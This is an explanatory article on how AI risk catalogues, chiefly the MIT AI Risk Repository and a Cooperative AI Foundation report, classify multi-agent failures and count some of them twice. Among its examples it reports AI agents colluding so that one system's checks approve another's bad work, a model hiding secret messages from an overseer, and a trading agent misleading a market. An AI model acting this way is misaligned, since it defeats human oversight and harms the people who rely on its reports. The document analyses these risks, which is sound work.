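# How AI risk catalogues classify multi-agent failures, and where they list the same failure twice

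## What is an AI risk catalogue, and when do two entries describe the same failure?

An AI risk catalogue is a published list of the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm, sorted under named headings. Governments, universities, companies and research foundations publish such lists and call them taxonomies, frameworks, repositories or reports. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74 of them into one database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and extracted 1,725 entries. They suggest that companies use the database's headings as a checklist in design reviews, and that auditors build their protocols around them.

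Anyone who works through a list in that way may treat one danger as two, or miss a danger that has no entry. These problems are easiest to see with failures that arise between AI agents, because different catalogues put them in quite different categories.

### Hazards, harms and agents that affect one another

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Its glossary defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A harm is the loss itself, such as a death, an injury, lost money or an interrupted service. A risk factor is a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe, such as poor cybersecurity, which helps criminals obtain and misuse an AI system. A failure mode is a way a system goes wrong.

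By that standard, most catalogue entries are not risks, since an entry such as "cascading failures" gives neither a probability nor a severity. Slattery and colleagues define risk more loosely, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, and acknowledge that their database leaves out likelihood, severity and the interactions between risks. Some entries name a hazard, some name a harm, and some name a condition that makes other problems worse.

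An AI agent is a system that uses tools and adapts its behaviour to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not one organisation runs them. A multi-agent failure is a harm that depends on how the agents interact and that no agent would cause by acting alone.

An invented example shows what that last condition requires. Three catering companies each run a purchasing agent, and the agents share price quotes with each other. If a price looks odd, each agent must find a second quote or, if there is none, ask a human buyer. Agent A misreads a supplier's list and records the price of a drum of cooking oil as €4.80 instead of €48. It passes the figure to Agent B, which passes it to Agent C. Each agent flags the price as odd but then finds a second quote, because the other two now hold the same figure.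 All three cancel their standing orders with suppliers who now look ten times too expensive, and on Monday the three kitchens have no oil.

If Agent A had worked alone, it would have found no second quote and asked a buyer, who would probably have spotted the decimal point. This is a multi-agent failure because the exchange of quotes turned a small error into a shortage. Without the rule, Agent A would have cancelled its order as soon as it misread the list. Its kitchen would still have run out of oil, but the other two agents would have played no part, so the failure would have been a single-agent one even though several agents were present.

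The case also shows how four catalogues could each describe Monday's events accurately and have no heading in common. One could classify them by the hazard, which was the misread price. Another could classify them by the failure mode, which was the way the error spread and came back looking like confirmation. A third could use a risk factor, the quotes passed along without any note of their origin, and a fourth could use the harm, the empty kitchens.

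*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws nearly the same boundary. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so it excludes alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals people intend for it. It includes errors that would be tolerable in isolation but compound across a network of agents, as in the oil price example.

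The boundary between single-system and multi-agent failures is not sharp, because someone has to decide what counts as a single system. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system in their glossary as something that can contain more than one model. If one vendor sold the three purchasing agents as a package, a reader could fairly describe the package as one system with a useless internal check, and the same events would no longer count as a multi-agent failure. No definition removes this difficulty entirely, but it helps to ask whether the parts make separate decisions based on information from one another, as the purchasing agents plainly do.

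### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Multi-agent failures often end up near the phrase "systemic risk", which has at least three meanings in this literature.

In one of them, used by Bengio and colleagues, the phrase refers to harm to society at large. In their introduction, they describe risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. In their glossary, they describe risks that come from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from what AI can do. The two topics they cover under the heading, labour markets and human autonomy, fit both descriptions. A simultaneous failure of thousands of identical agents would fit the first better, because it results from wide deployment but need not change anyone's habits or institutions.

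In the sense familiar from finance, a systemic failure is one that spreads through the connections between parts of a system, as when one bank defaults and its creditors then default in turn. The oil price error is a very small systemic failure in this sense, but it is not one in the society-wide sense.

The third meaning is legal. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that makes a model to the businesses that build on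 it. Under *Recital 111*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if it meets a set threshold of computing operations.

The legal sense therefore applies to a model and depends on how powerful the model is and how far its effects reach, whether or not agents interact. The Act's recitals include contagion as one of several examples, describing an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, but the Act does not require it.

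The same danger can be systemic in one of the three senses and not in another. If one of the most advanced models helps a novice make a biological weapon, that clearly fits the Act's definition, but Bengio and colleagues put biological weapons under malicious use and keep "systemic" for other things. They warn readers twice that the Act uses the term differently, but a reader who matches headings by wording alone will still make mistakes.

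### Four relations that pass for overlap

Psychologists call it a jingle fallacy when people take two different things to be the same because they share a name, and a jangle fallacy when people take one thing to be two because it has two names. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that both fallacies hold back cumulative knowledge and make studies hard to compare. Slattery and colleagues apply the terms to AI risk. Their example of a jingle fallacy is "privacy", which in one framework means the risk that a model leaks sensitive information from its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance.

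The two fallacies cover only part of what people call overlap between catalogues. Four relations need separating, because each calls for a different response.

The MIT database's heading for multi-agent risks includes the term "cascading failures", while Hammond and colleagues use "error propagation". The oil price example fits both terms. At least for cases like this, someone merging the two lists can treat the terms as one entry without losing anything.

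Two catalogues can use the same name for different failures. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, among agents whose aims partly agree and partly clash, that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another. This includes warfare, but also fishing fleets emptying a shared sea without fighting. They note that other writers use the word more narrowly. If another catalogue uses "conflict" only for armed escalation, its entry matches only part of theirs, so their broader entry needs to be split before the two are compared.

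A catalogue may list a cause and its effect as separate entries. The MIT database has one heading for AI that possesses dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyber-offence, and another for cyberattacks and weapons. When a criminal uses a capable model to write malware, both headings apply to one chain of events. Neither heading is redundant, because a developer can measure the capability before release and a defender can prepare for the attack. But anyone who adds the two together has counted one danger twice. Hammond and colleagues reduce this problem by separating risk factors from failure modes. Private information, for instance, is a factor that can lead to miscoordination between agents with the same goal or to conflict between agents with different goals. One cause can have several effects, which is a good reason not to merge it with any of them.

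The 1,725 entries in the MIT database include both broad categories and their subcategories. Slattery and colleagues give "Privacy risks" as an example of a category and the leaking of sensitive information as an example of a subcategory. An indented list makes this relationship clear, but a count of all the entries includes both, so the total is the number of entries earlier writers made rather than the number of distinct risks.

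Only two names for one failure is duplication in the strict sense. With the other three relations, deleting an entry would throw information away.

### A test of sameness

Two entries describe the same failure when they share a mechanism, the same kinds of actor and the same harm. The mechanism is the series of steps that leads to the loss. The actors are whoever takes those steps, whether AI agents, the people who run them or an outside attacker. The harm covers both what is lost and who loses it.

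Small changes to the oil case show why all three conditions matter. Suppose the agents never exchange quotes, but all run on the same model, which misreads decimal points in one supplier's lists. Three kitchens run out of oil again. The actors and the harm are the same, but nothing passes between the agents, so the failure is correlated rather than cascading. Recording where each quote came from would have stopped the cascade, but it doesn't help when all three agents misread the list in the same way. Preventing that requires different models or an independent check.

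Or suppose that a dishonest supplier plants the false price to drive out its rivals. The price spreads in the same way and the kitchens are just as empty, but the actors now include a human attacker, so the failure also belongs under security. Finally, suppose the error is reversed, so that the agents mistake €48 for €480, find that price confirmed everywhere they check, and remove oil from every menu. The mechanism and the actors stay the same, but the harm is different, because the kitchens keep working and the customers lose some choice of dishes.

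That last variation shows a weakness in the test. Someone who wants to prevent cascades will not care much whether one ends in a shortage or a dull menu, and might reasonably prefer to compare mechanisms alone. An insurer might prefer to compare only the harms. Requiring all three to match tends to keep entries apart, so the test will miss some overlap that a looser one would catch, but the overlap it does find is harder to dispute.

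Whether two entries match also depends on how much detail the description of each part includes. If the description is only "AI caused a loss", every failure is the same, but with enough detail no two incidents match. A workable level of detail separates two failures only when they would need different remedies or different parties in charge of the remedy. Readers will sometimes disagree about when that is so.

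Many entries are too vague to compare. Slattery and colleagues set aside 136 of their 1,725 entries because the source gave too little information to judge who caused the risk, whether anyone intended it, or when it arose. Comparing the steps of two mechanisms takes much more detail than that, so the number of entries too vague for the test of sameness must be larger. For these entries, we cannot tell whether they describe the same failure as another entry or a different one.

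### The catalogues side by side

The catalogues also have different purposes, which explains much about their headings. Two shorter lists should be considered alongside the three already introduced. According to Hammond and colleagues' summary, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) frames society-wide risks in terms of delegation to AI systems and the responsibilities of those who delegate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides catastrophes into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs.

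| Catalogue | Publisher and date | Purpose | Sorting principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues | MIT-based team, in the journal *Patterns*, March 2026 | Bring existing lists into one database | Cause; separately, type of hazard or harm |
| International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, February 2026 | Give policymakers the evidence on emerging risks | Misuse, malfunction or society-wide effect |
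| Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI, by Hammond and colleagues | Cooperative AI Foundation, February 2025 | Identify risks that are new or harder with several agents | Agents' incentives and whether cooperation is wanted; risk factors apart |
| TASRA, by Critch and Russell | Preprint, 2023 | Analyse society-wide risks | Delegation and responsibility |
| An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks, by Hendrycks and co-authors | Preprint, 2023 | Survey possible catastrophes | Source of the danger |

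## How does the MIT AI Risk Repository file multi-agent risks?

The AI Risk Repository has one heading for failures between AI agents, subdomain 7.6, "Multi-agent risks". Only five of the repository's 74 source documents have an entry there. *TASRA* and the two editions of the International AI Safety Report in the repository have none. The number depends partly on how many authors write about such failures, but also on how the repository's team files its entries and when they created the heading.

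### How the team collected its entries

On 4 April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language documents that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "hazard". They then followed citations to and from the documents they kept, and asked the authors and other experts what the search had missed. The first version of the repository had 43 documents, and later suggestions from experts and the public brought the total to 74.

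To be included in the repository, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and apply to more than one place or industry. After registering their review plan, the team also decided to exclude documents about a single category of risk. Read strictly, that criterion would exclude any report devoted to multi-agent failures, but the team included one by Hammond and colleagues. The criterion may still exclude other specialist lists, so the repository probably under-represents them.

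Five team members copied the risks into a spreadsheet, recording the name, description and page number of each category and subcategory. They tried to stay close to the source text. Coders later classified each risk as its source presented it, without inferring causes or intentions that the source left out. A multi-agent failure that an author mentions without giving it its own category may therefore never become an entry.

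### Two taxonomies and two rules for ties

Slattery and colleagues thought existing frameworks fell into two kinds. Some describe how, when or why a risk arises, and others list particular hazards and harms. Neither kind could cover everything in the other, so the team built two taxonomies and coded its entries against both.

The repository's Causal Taxonomy has three factors. "Entity" is whoever's decision or action leads to the risk: a human, an AI system, or "other". "Intent" is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Deployment here means use by end users rather than only by developers. By that definition, agents that collude during a company's internal tests have failed before deployment.

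The Domain Taxonomy sorts hazards and harms into seven domains, such as "Privacy & security" and "Misinformation", and divides these into 24 subdomains.

The team adapted both taxonomies from older ones using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They coded a sample of entries with a published taxonomy, changed its categories to accommodate the entries that did not fit, and repeated the process until every relevant entry had a place. The Causal Taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Domain Taxonomy started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, by Weidinger and colleagues (2022), which has six areas of risk. Many risks involving the safety and failures of AI systems did not fit any of the six, so the team added a seventh domain for them. Subdomain 7.6 is now the last heading in that domain.

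Many entries fit more than one category, and each taxonomy has a different rule for them. In the Causal Taxonomy, an entry that involves both humans and AI goes under "other". An early draft had separate levels for "both" and "unclear". The final version merges them into "other", so that level includes both shared and unknown causes.

In the Domain Taxonomy, coders place each risk in the single most relevant category, a method called single-label coding. Multi-label coding would put a risk under every category that fits. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that many risks span several of them. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which fits both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors & misuse".

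Coders file entries with a mixed or unclear cause under "other", so users of the repository can count them. But coders record only the domain they chose for each entry, so users can't count the entries that nearly went under a different one.

The example of the three purchasing agents that spread a misread price for cooking oil shows how much can depend on that choice. The causal coding is easy because AI systems made the decisions, nobody intended the outcome, and the agents were already in use. The domain is harder to settle. Agent A's misreading belongs under 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". The spread of the wrong price resembles 3.1, "False or misleading information", whose definition includes AI systems that inadvertently spread incorrect information. The false confirmation that the agents gave one another belongs under 7.6.

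If one author described the event mainly as a reading error and another called it a cascade, a coder would probably file the first account under 7.3 and the second under 7.6. The repository would then list the same kind of failure twice, and a user who looked under only one heading would miss the other entry.

### What subdomain 7.6 covers

The repository's team added subdomain 7.6 in the third version, in April 2025. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the update by the law firm Burges Salmon, links the new subdomain to recent research on complex interactions between agents.

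The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, runs the repository and its website. The short definition of 7.6, which appears in the paper and on the Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page, gives two sources of multi-agent risk. One is the agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion. The other is the structure of the system, in which failures can cascade, attackers can find new weak points, and selection pressures can favour harmful behaviour. The agents may also lack information about one another, or reasons to trust one another.

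Slattery and colleagues also give a longer description, which relies heavily on the report by Hammond and colleagues. It lists three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that contribute to them. The short definition omits miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, so an auditor who used the website as a checklist could easily overlook that failure.

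The short definition also lists failure modes, such as cascading failures, alongside risk factors, such as a lack of shared information. As a result, one entry under 7.6 may describe a cause and another its effect.

Most of the repository's other headings name a kind of hazard or harm, such as fraud or environmental damage, but whether a risk belongs under 7.6 depends on whether several agents interact. Every multi-agent failure also harms someone, so it will nearly always fit another heading too. For instance, the "new security vulnerabilities" in 7.6's definition also fit 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks".

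### The figures, and how many entries they come from

Subdomain 7.6 accounts for 3% of the risks in the repository, and 7% of the documents have at least one entry there. Slattery and colleagues give percentages for each causal factor but no count of entries. Between 44 and 60 entries would round to 3% of the database, and 53 is the only total in that range that fits every percentage they publish for the subdomain. The counts in the table are based on that total.

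| Causal factor | Share of subdomain 7.6 | Implied entries | Share of whole database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 66% | 35 | 42% |
| Entity: human | 6% | 3 | 38% |
| Entity: other or ambiguous | 28% | 15 | 20% |
| Intent: intentional | 28% | 15 | 35% |
| Intent: unintentional | 43% | 23 | 35% |
| Intent: other or unclear | 28% | 15 | 30% |
| Timing: before deployment | 2% | 1 | 13% |
| Timing: after deployment | 83% | 44 | 62% |
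| Timing: other or unclear | 15% | 8 | 25% |

Compared with other risks in the database, multi-agent risks are listed more often as caused by AI systems and far more often as occurring after deployment. The timing is unsurprising, since many agents from different developers interact only once people are using them.

The 66% for AI measures how authors describe these risks, not who is responsible for them. In the oil case, people designed the rule that let the agents confirm each other's prices, but an account focused on the agents' decisions would still be coded as AI-caused. The factor is also a poor fit for interactions, because coders look for one main entity and a multi-agent failure has several. That may be why "other" is more common here than in the database as a whole.

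Single-label coding may also explain part of the very low human share in subdomain 7.6. Human decisions or actions account for 78% of the entries in subdomain 2.2 and between 72% and 81% in the three subdomains on malicious actors. A case in which a criminal turns a network of agents against its owner fits those headings and also fits 7.6. A coder who must choose one may well prefer the heading about attacks, which would leave 7.6 mainly with cases that have no human culprit. The published figures fit this explanation but cannot confirm it.

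The 53 entries also come from only five documents, an average of nearly 11 per document. The next highest average is about six, for "Exposure to toxic content", and most subdomains average fewer than five.

The report by Hammond and colleagues probably supplies most of the 53 entries, because it is the only one of the five documents devoted to multi-agent risk. The percentages show only that it supplies at most 49, since each of the other four documents must have at least one entry. If it does supply most of them, the figures of 66%, 43% and 83% largely reflect how one group of authors phrased its list. They would then be weak evidence about the wider literature, and even weaker evidence about how often such failures occur.

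### Where the repository puts particular documents

Besides Hammond and colleagues' report, four documents have an entry under 7.6. Two are broad taxonomies, by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) and Uuk and colleagues (2025). The other two were added to the repository in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). One is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues (2024) that covers multi-agent safety failures among other topics. The other is listed in the paper's tables as Tse (2025) and, judging by its place in the list, is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

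| Document | Joined the repository | Subdomains with an entry | Entry under 7.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond (2025) | April 2025 | 1 | Yes |
| Gipiškis (2024) | April 2025 | 20 | Yes |
| Uuk (2025) | April 2025 | 18 | Yes |
| Anwar (2024) | December 2025 | 11 | Yes |
| Tse (2025) | December 2025 | 9 | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 edition | December 2024 | 11 | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | April 2025 | 11 | No |
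| An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023) | August 2024 | 6 | No |
| TASRA (2023) | August 2024 | 4 | No |

The dates come from combining the paper's document numbering with the number that the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists for each version. For the December 2025 group, the names also match.

The repository classifies each risk in a document separately, under the subdomain that fits it best, so one document can appear under many subdomains. It files every risk from Hammond and colleagues' report under multi-agent risks, rather than by type of harm. Yet its own description of that subdomain, which draws on the report, mentions military escalation, market manipulation and security vulnerabilities. Someone who filters the database for weapons or security will find none of the report's entries.

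*TASRA*'s entries, by contrast, are under 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm), 6.4 (competitive dynamics), 6.5 (governance failure) and 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). If any of the scenarios behind those entries involves several AI systems, the coding doesn't show it.

The numbering also differs between the paper and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, so it matters which one a code was copied from. In the paper, 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud, but the website swaps the two numbers. A reader who looks up *TASRA*'s "4.2" from the paper on the website will find "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Headings are therefore safer than numbers in a crosswalk, a table that matches the headings of one catalogue with those of another.

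The 2024 and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report each have entries under 11 of the repository's subdomains. They share ten, including one for cyberattacks and weapons and one for AI pursuing its own goals. The eleventh is overreliance for the 2024 edition and lack of capability or robustness for the 2025 edition.

### Why no early document has an entry

Five of the 18 documents added in April 2025 or later have a 7.6 entry, and none of the 56 earlier documents do. If five documents were picked at random from the 72 with codable risks, all five would be among the latest 18 about once in 1,600 tries.

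One likely explanation is that the team never rechecked the older documents after creating the heading. This would follow from best-fit synthesis, in which a new category usually comes from entries that fit no existing one. By April 2025, every relevant risk in the older documents already had a category. A cascade from a 2023 paper might have been under 7.3 for months, and nothing in the procedure would automatically prompt a coder to move it.

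The published record is consistent with this. Slattery and colleagues' 2025 preprint covered 65 documents and reported that 5% had a 7.6 entry. That works out to three documents, which matches the three from the April 2025 group. The final tables have those three plus two from the December group, so apparently no older document gained an entry at either update. The change log also lists only additions.

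But the older documents may also contain less about interacting agents. Some date from years when few people used AI agents, so even a careful second reading might have moved very few entries to the new heading. The publication dates are some evidence against this being the full explanation, since two of the five documents with an entry under the heading are from 2024, as are several of the documents added before the heading existed.

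The 2025 International AI Safety Report has no entry under 7.6, although it joined the repository in the same group as Hammond and colleagues' report. A missing second reading therefore cannot explain the gap. Either the report does not present a multi-agent failure as a separate risk, or a coder thought another heading fitted better. Both explanations could also apply to the older documents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the December 2025 version added about 200 categories of risk, but the total rose by only 113, from 1,612 to 1,725. The team may have counted in two different ways, or it may have deleted or merged older entries. If it revised older entries, it could also have recoded some of them. The claim that the early documents were never reread is therefore still an inference, though a fairly well-supported one.

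The answer affects how people interpret the 7%. Slattery and colleagues list multi-agent risks among the least-mentioned subdomains, and they suggest using the database to find under-represented topics. If the older documents mentioned multi-agent risks at the same rate as the latest 18, about 15 more documents would have an entry, raising the share to 28%. That rate is almost certainly too high for older work, but it shows how much the apparent gap in the literature could depend on when the heading was added.

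### How reliable the coding is

Three authors did the coding, with a single reviewer coding each risk and discussing it with the team where that seemed useful. This is probably good enough for a risk that fits one heading well. But two careful people could easily code a multi-agent failure differently, and with one coder per risk there is no measure of how often they would.

The team reports how often reviewers agreed at an earlier stage, when they were choosing which documents to include in the repository. Two people who screened the same 23 search results agreed on 21 of them, and they agreed on all the full texts that both checked. These figures don't measure whether a second coder would put the same risk under 7.6, and no outside group has tested the reliability of the coding.

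The repository does not record how risks interact, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap for multi-agent failures, because one risk often leads to another. In the oil case, Agent A's lack of robustness set off a cascade among all three agents. The database can hold one entry for the lack of robustness and another for the cascade, but it has no causal link between them, so a user who reads only one entry will not see the whole chain of events.

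To test how much giving each entry only one heading matters, two coders could independently file the same sample of entries under every heading that fits, without seeing the original codes. If 7.6 often appeared as an additional label, its current count would be too low. If the coders disagreed about 7.6 more than about other headings, its definition would need revising. The sample would have to include documents from before April 2025, which are the most likely to contain multi-agent failures under other names.

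### The latest version

The December 2025 version appears to be the most recent. In late 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced plans for quarterly updates in 2025 and a possible larger revision that could add or remove categories. Two versions came out in 2025. Slattery and colleagues now say they review the repository twice a year. Between March and December 2025, they received 78 suggestions and accepted nine documents.

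In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website still listed 74 frameworks and 24 subdomains. An August 2026 copy of the initiative's guide to its pages lists no repository update after December 2025. The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out in February, so the repository has no codes for it under 7.6 or any other heading.

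## How do reports written about multi-agent systems sort the failures?

The MIT repository files everything in the report by Hammond and colleagues under a single heading, "Multi-agent risks". The report itself uses ten headings, three for failure modes and seven for risk factors. Other specialists in multi-agent systems have divided the subject quite differently.

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on multi-agent failures for the Australian government. The 2025 report covers agents that one organisation controls. The 2026 report adds agents that belong to different organisations, including unfamiliar ones on the open internet. Hammond and colleagues define their failure modes by the agents' objectives, while the Gradient reports sort failures by how they happen. The 2026 report also sorts them by who could intervene.

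### Two questions, three failure modes

Hammond and colleagues first ask whether people want the agents to cooperate. Drivers want petrol stations to compete, so if the stations' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, the cooperation is itself the failure, which Hammond and colleagues call collusion. If people do want the agents to cooperate, a failure to do so is miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ.

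Agents share a goal, in this sense, only if they prefer exactly the same outcomes, like teammates who don't mind who scores as long as the team wins. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win are rivals. People seldom have identical preferences, but a company can give any number of agents the same goal. Agents with different owners can also come close to sharing a goal. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road would both lose far more from a crash than either could gain from risky overtaking.

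Hammond and colleagues list no failure mode for cases in which people want agents with completely opposed goals to cooperate, because one agent can gain only what another loses and they have nothing to gain jointly by cooperating.

Agents can collude whether they have different goals, as rival sellers do, or the same goal. Several proposals for making AI safe have one system check another's work, and these proposals fail if the two systems cooperate to get bad work approved.

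Sorting by incentives is useful because progress in AI may affect the three failure modes differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better at achieving.

The evidence in the report supports this only in part. In one experiment on secret messages, GPT-4 got hidden content past an overseer 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, and the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. That fits the prediction for collusion. For conflict, the report describes a test in which 15 language models had to share resources such as fish stocks and pasture. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. This suggests that weaker models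 did no better, so greater capability may have helped.

Hammond and colleagues consider a 2019 paper by David Manheim the closest to their own work, though it has a different starting point. Manheim traces multi-agent failures to over-optimisation, in which a system pursues its target so hard that its behaviour departs from what the designer intended, for instance because the measure of success contains an error. Hammond and colleagues find this helpful for some of their risk factors but not all.

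### Two careful drivers and a blocked ambulance

Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with their own driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy to follow the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, which paired a situation with the correct response, and people reviewed them. In the test, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described a traffic scene to both models, and each model chose an action.

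The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5%. Models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40, or 5%.

Both specialised models had the same aim, and each followed a rule that works well when everyone follows it. Testing either model alone would probably have found nothing wrong. With only 40 simulations per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

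The experiment is weaker evidence about real roads. The researchers created the clash deliberately by combining rules from two countries whose drivers rarely meet. They showed that incompatible conventions can block an ambulance, but not how often real vehicles would have them. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a newer one might work out from the scene which country it was in. Hammond and colleagues expect better language skills to prevent many failures of this kind. They are more concerned about situations where agents must decide in a split second or where communication takes too many resources.

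The report's index of cases lists the experiment under miscoordination and under two risk factors, information asymmetries and selection pressures. Both factors fit because neither model knew the other's rule and training had given each a different one.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues describe their seven risk factors as largely independent of the agents' goals. The table gives one of their examples for each factor. The example for emergent agency is hypothetical, and the others come from real events or experiments.

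| Risk factor | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading others in the market |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves | Bots meant to improve discussion in an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human members |
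| Selection pressures | Training, and people's choices about which agents to keep, favour harmful traits or abilities | In a game played over several generations, groups of agents based on three different models cooperated at very different rates |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops or become unpredictable | Two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
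| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | The Soviet Union built an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that none of its members has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together design dangerous compounds |
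| Multi-agent security | Interacting agents give attackers new methods and new targets | A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few safeguards together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either alone |

The same factor can lead to different failure modes because its effect depends on the agents' goals. Suppose one kitchen would sell a spare drum of cooking oil for €45 or more, and another would pay up to €50. Neither kitchen's agent knows the other's limit.

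If the kitchens belong to rival companies, both agents have a reason to hide their limits. The seller's agent asks for €55, hoping for a better deal, the buyer's agent walks away, and the kitchens miss a sale at €48 that would have suited both. Hammond and colleagues would call this conflict. If one company owns both kitchens, the agents have no reason to hide anything. But if the message about the spare drum arrives after the second kitchen has ordered elsewhere, the drum still goes to waste, and the failure is miscoordination. A faster message would solve the single company's problem but not the rivals' problem, because their agents could already have shared their limits and chose not to.

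Hammond and colleagues note that security failures can cause miscoordination or collusion as well as conflict, even though an attack sounds like conflict because someone is acting against someone else.

Several factors can contribute to one failure. In an example from Hammond and colleagues' report, private information starts a conflict between agents, feedback between them escalates it, and a lack of trust prevents them from resolving it. Hammond and colleagues describe their factors as "not necessarily exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

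The index of 13 case studies lists more than half the cases under two risk factors, but none under two failure modes. We would expect this if the failure modes come from two questions that each have one answer per case.

Five of the 13 cases have no assigned failure mode. They include the 2010 flash crash, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and a malicious image that could spread instructions through a network of up to a million agents. Hammond and colleagues explain that many multi-agent risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than from skilled pursuit of a goal, and they discuss these risks under the risk factors.

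The seven risk factors include actual failures as well as the conditions that cause them. The report names 33 specific instances, eight under the three failure modes and 25 under the risk factors. A checklist based only on the failure modes would miss those 25.

This report's ten headings and 33 instances make 43 possible entries, which is consistent with the estimate that it supplies most of the MIT repository's entries on multi-agent risks.

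The report concentrates on technical causes, so it has no separate failure mode or risk factor for questions of responsibility. Hammond and colleagues discuss legal liability, blurred accountability and the gradual loss of privacy in a later chapter on implications for governance and ethics. Someone who copied only the ten headings would omit these topics.

### Extortion appears twice

Hammond and colleagues list extortion once under a failure mode and again under a risk factor.

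The entry under conflict is "Coercion and Extortion". It covers threats against people, such as a threat to reveal private information that AI surveillance tools have collected, and threats against AI systems that act for people, such as hacking one to limit its resources. Such threats could become cheaper and more common if AI systems get better at attacking computers and defences do not keep up.

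The entry under commitment and trust is "Threats and Extortion", and the main concern is whether the victim believes the threat. Ransomware, for instance, is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Victims have less reason to pay if they suspect the criminals will keep the data locked anyway. They would be more likely to pay an attacker who could make a binding commitment to restore the data.

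These two entries describe the same failure by the test of sameness. In both, someone threatens a victim who believes the threat, and the victim either gives something up or suffers the threatened harm. A successful extorter needs both the power to do damage and a way to be believed, and the entries emphasise different parts of this mechanism.

The two entries also have different remedies. Better computer security would reduce the attacker's power to do damage, while limits on the commitments AI agents can make would reduce the attacker's credibility. Either remedy could stop the same ransomware attack, so an auditor should record one failure with two possible remedies.

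The repetition causes little trouble for someone reading the whole report, because Hammond and colleagues cross-reference the two discussions. But someone who copies the headings into a spreadsheet loses the cross-references and counts extortion twice.

### When one organisation controls every agent

Hammond and colleagues consider agents with any combination of owners. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. In one example, a human-resources agent processes a new employee, IT agents provide access to the company's systems, and finance agents set up the payroll.

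The first of the two Gradient reports, it names six failure modes:

- Cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's errors spread to others and grow stronger.
- Inter-agent communication failures, in which agents misunderstand each other, lose information or get stuck in repetitive exchanges.
- Monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses.
- Conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them independently.
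- Deficient theory of mind, in which an agent makes wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do.
- Mixed motive dynamics, in which each agent sensibly pursues its own objective and the combined result is poor.

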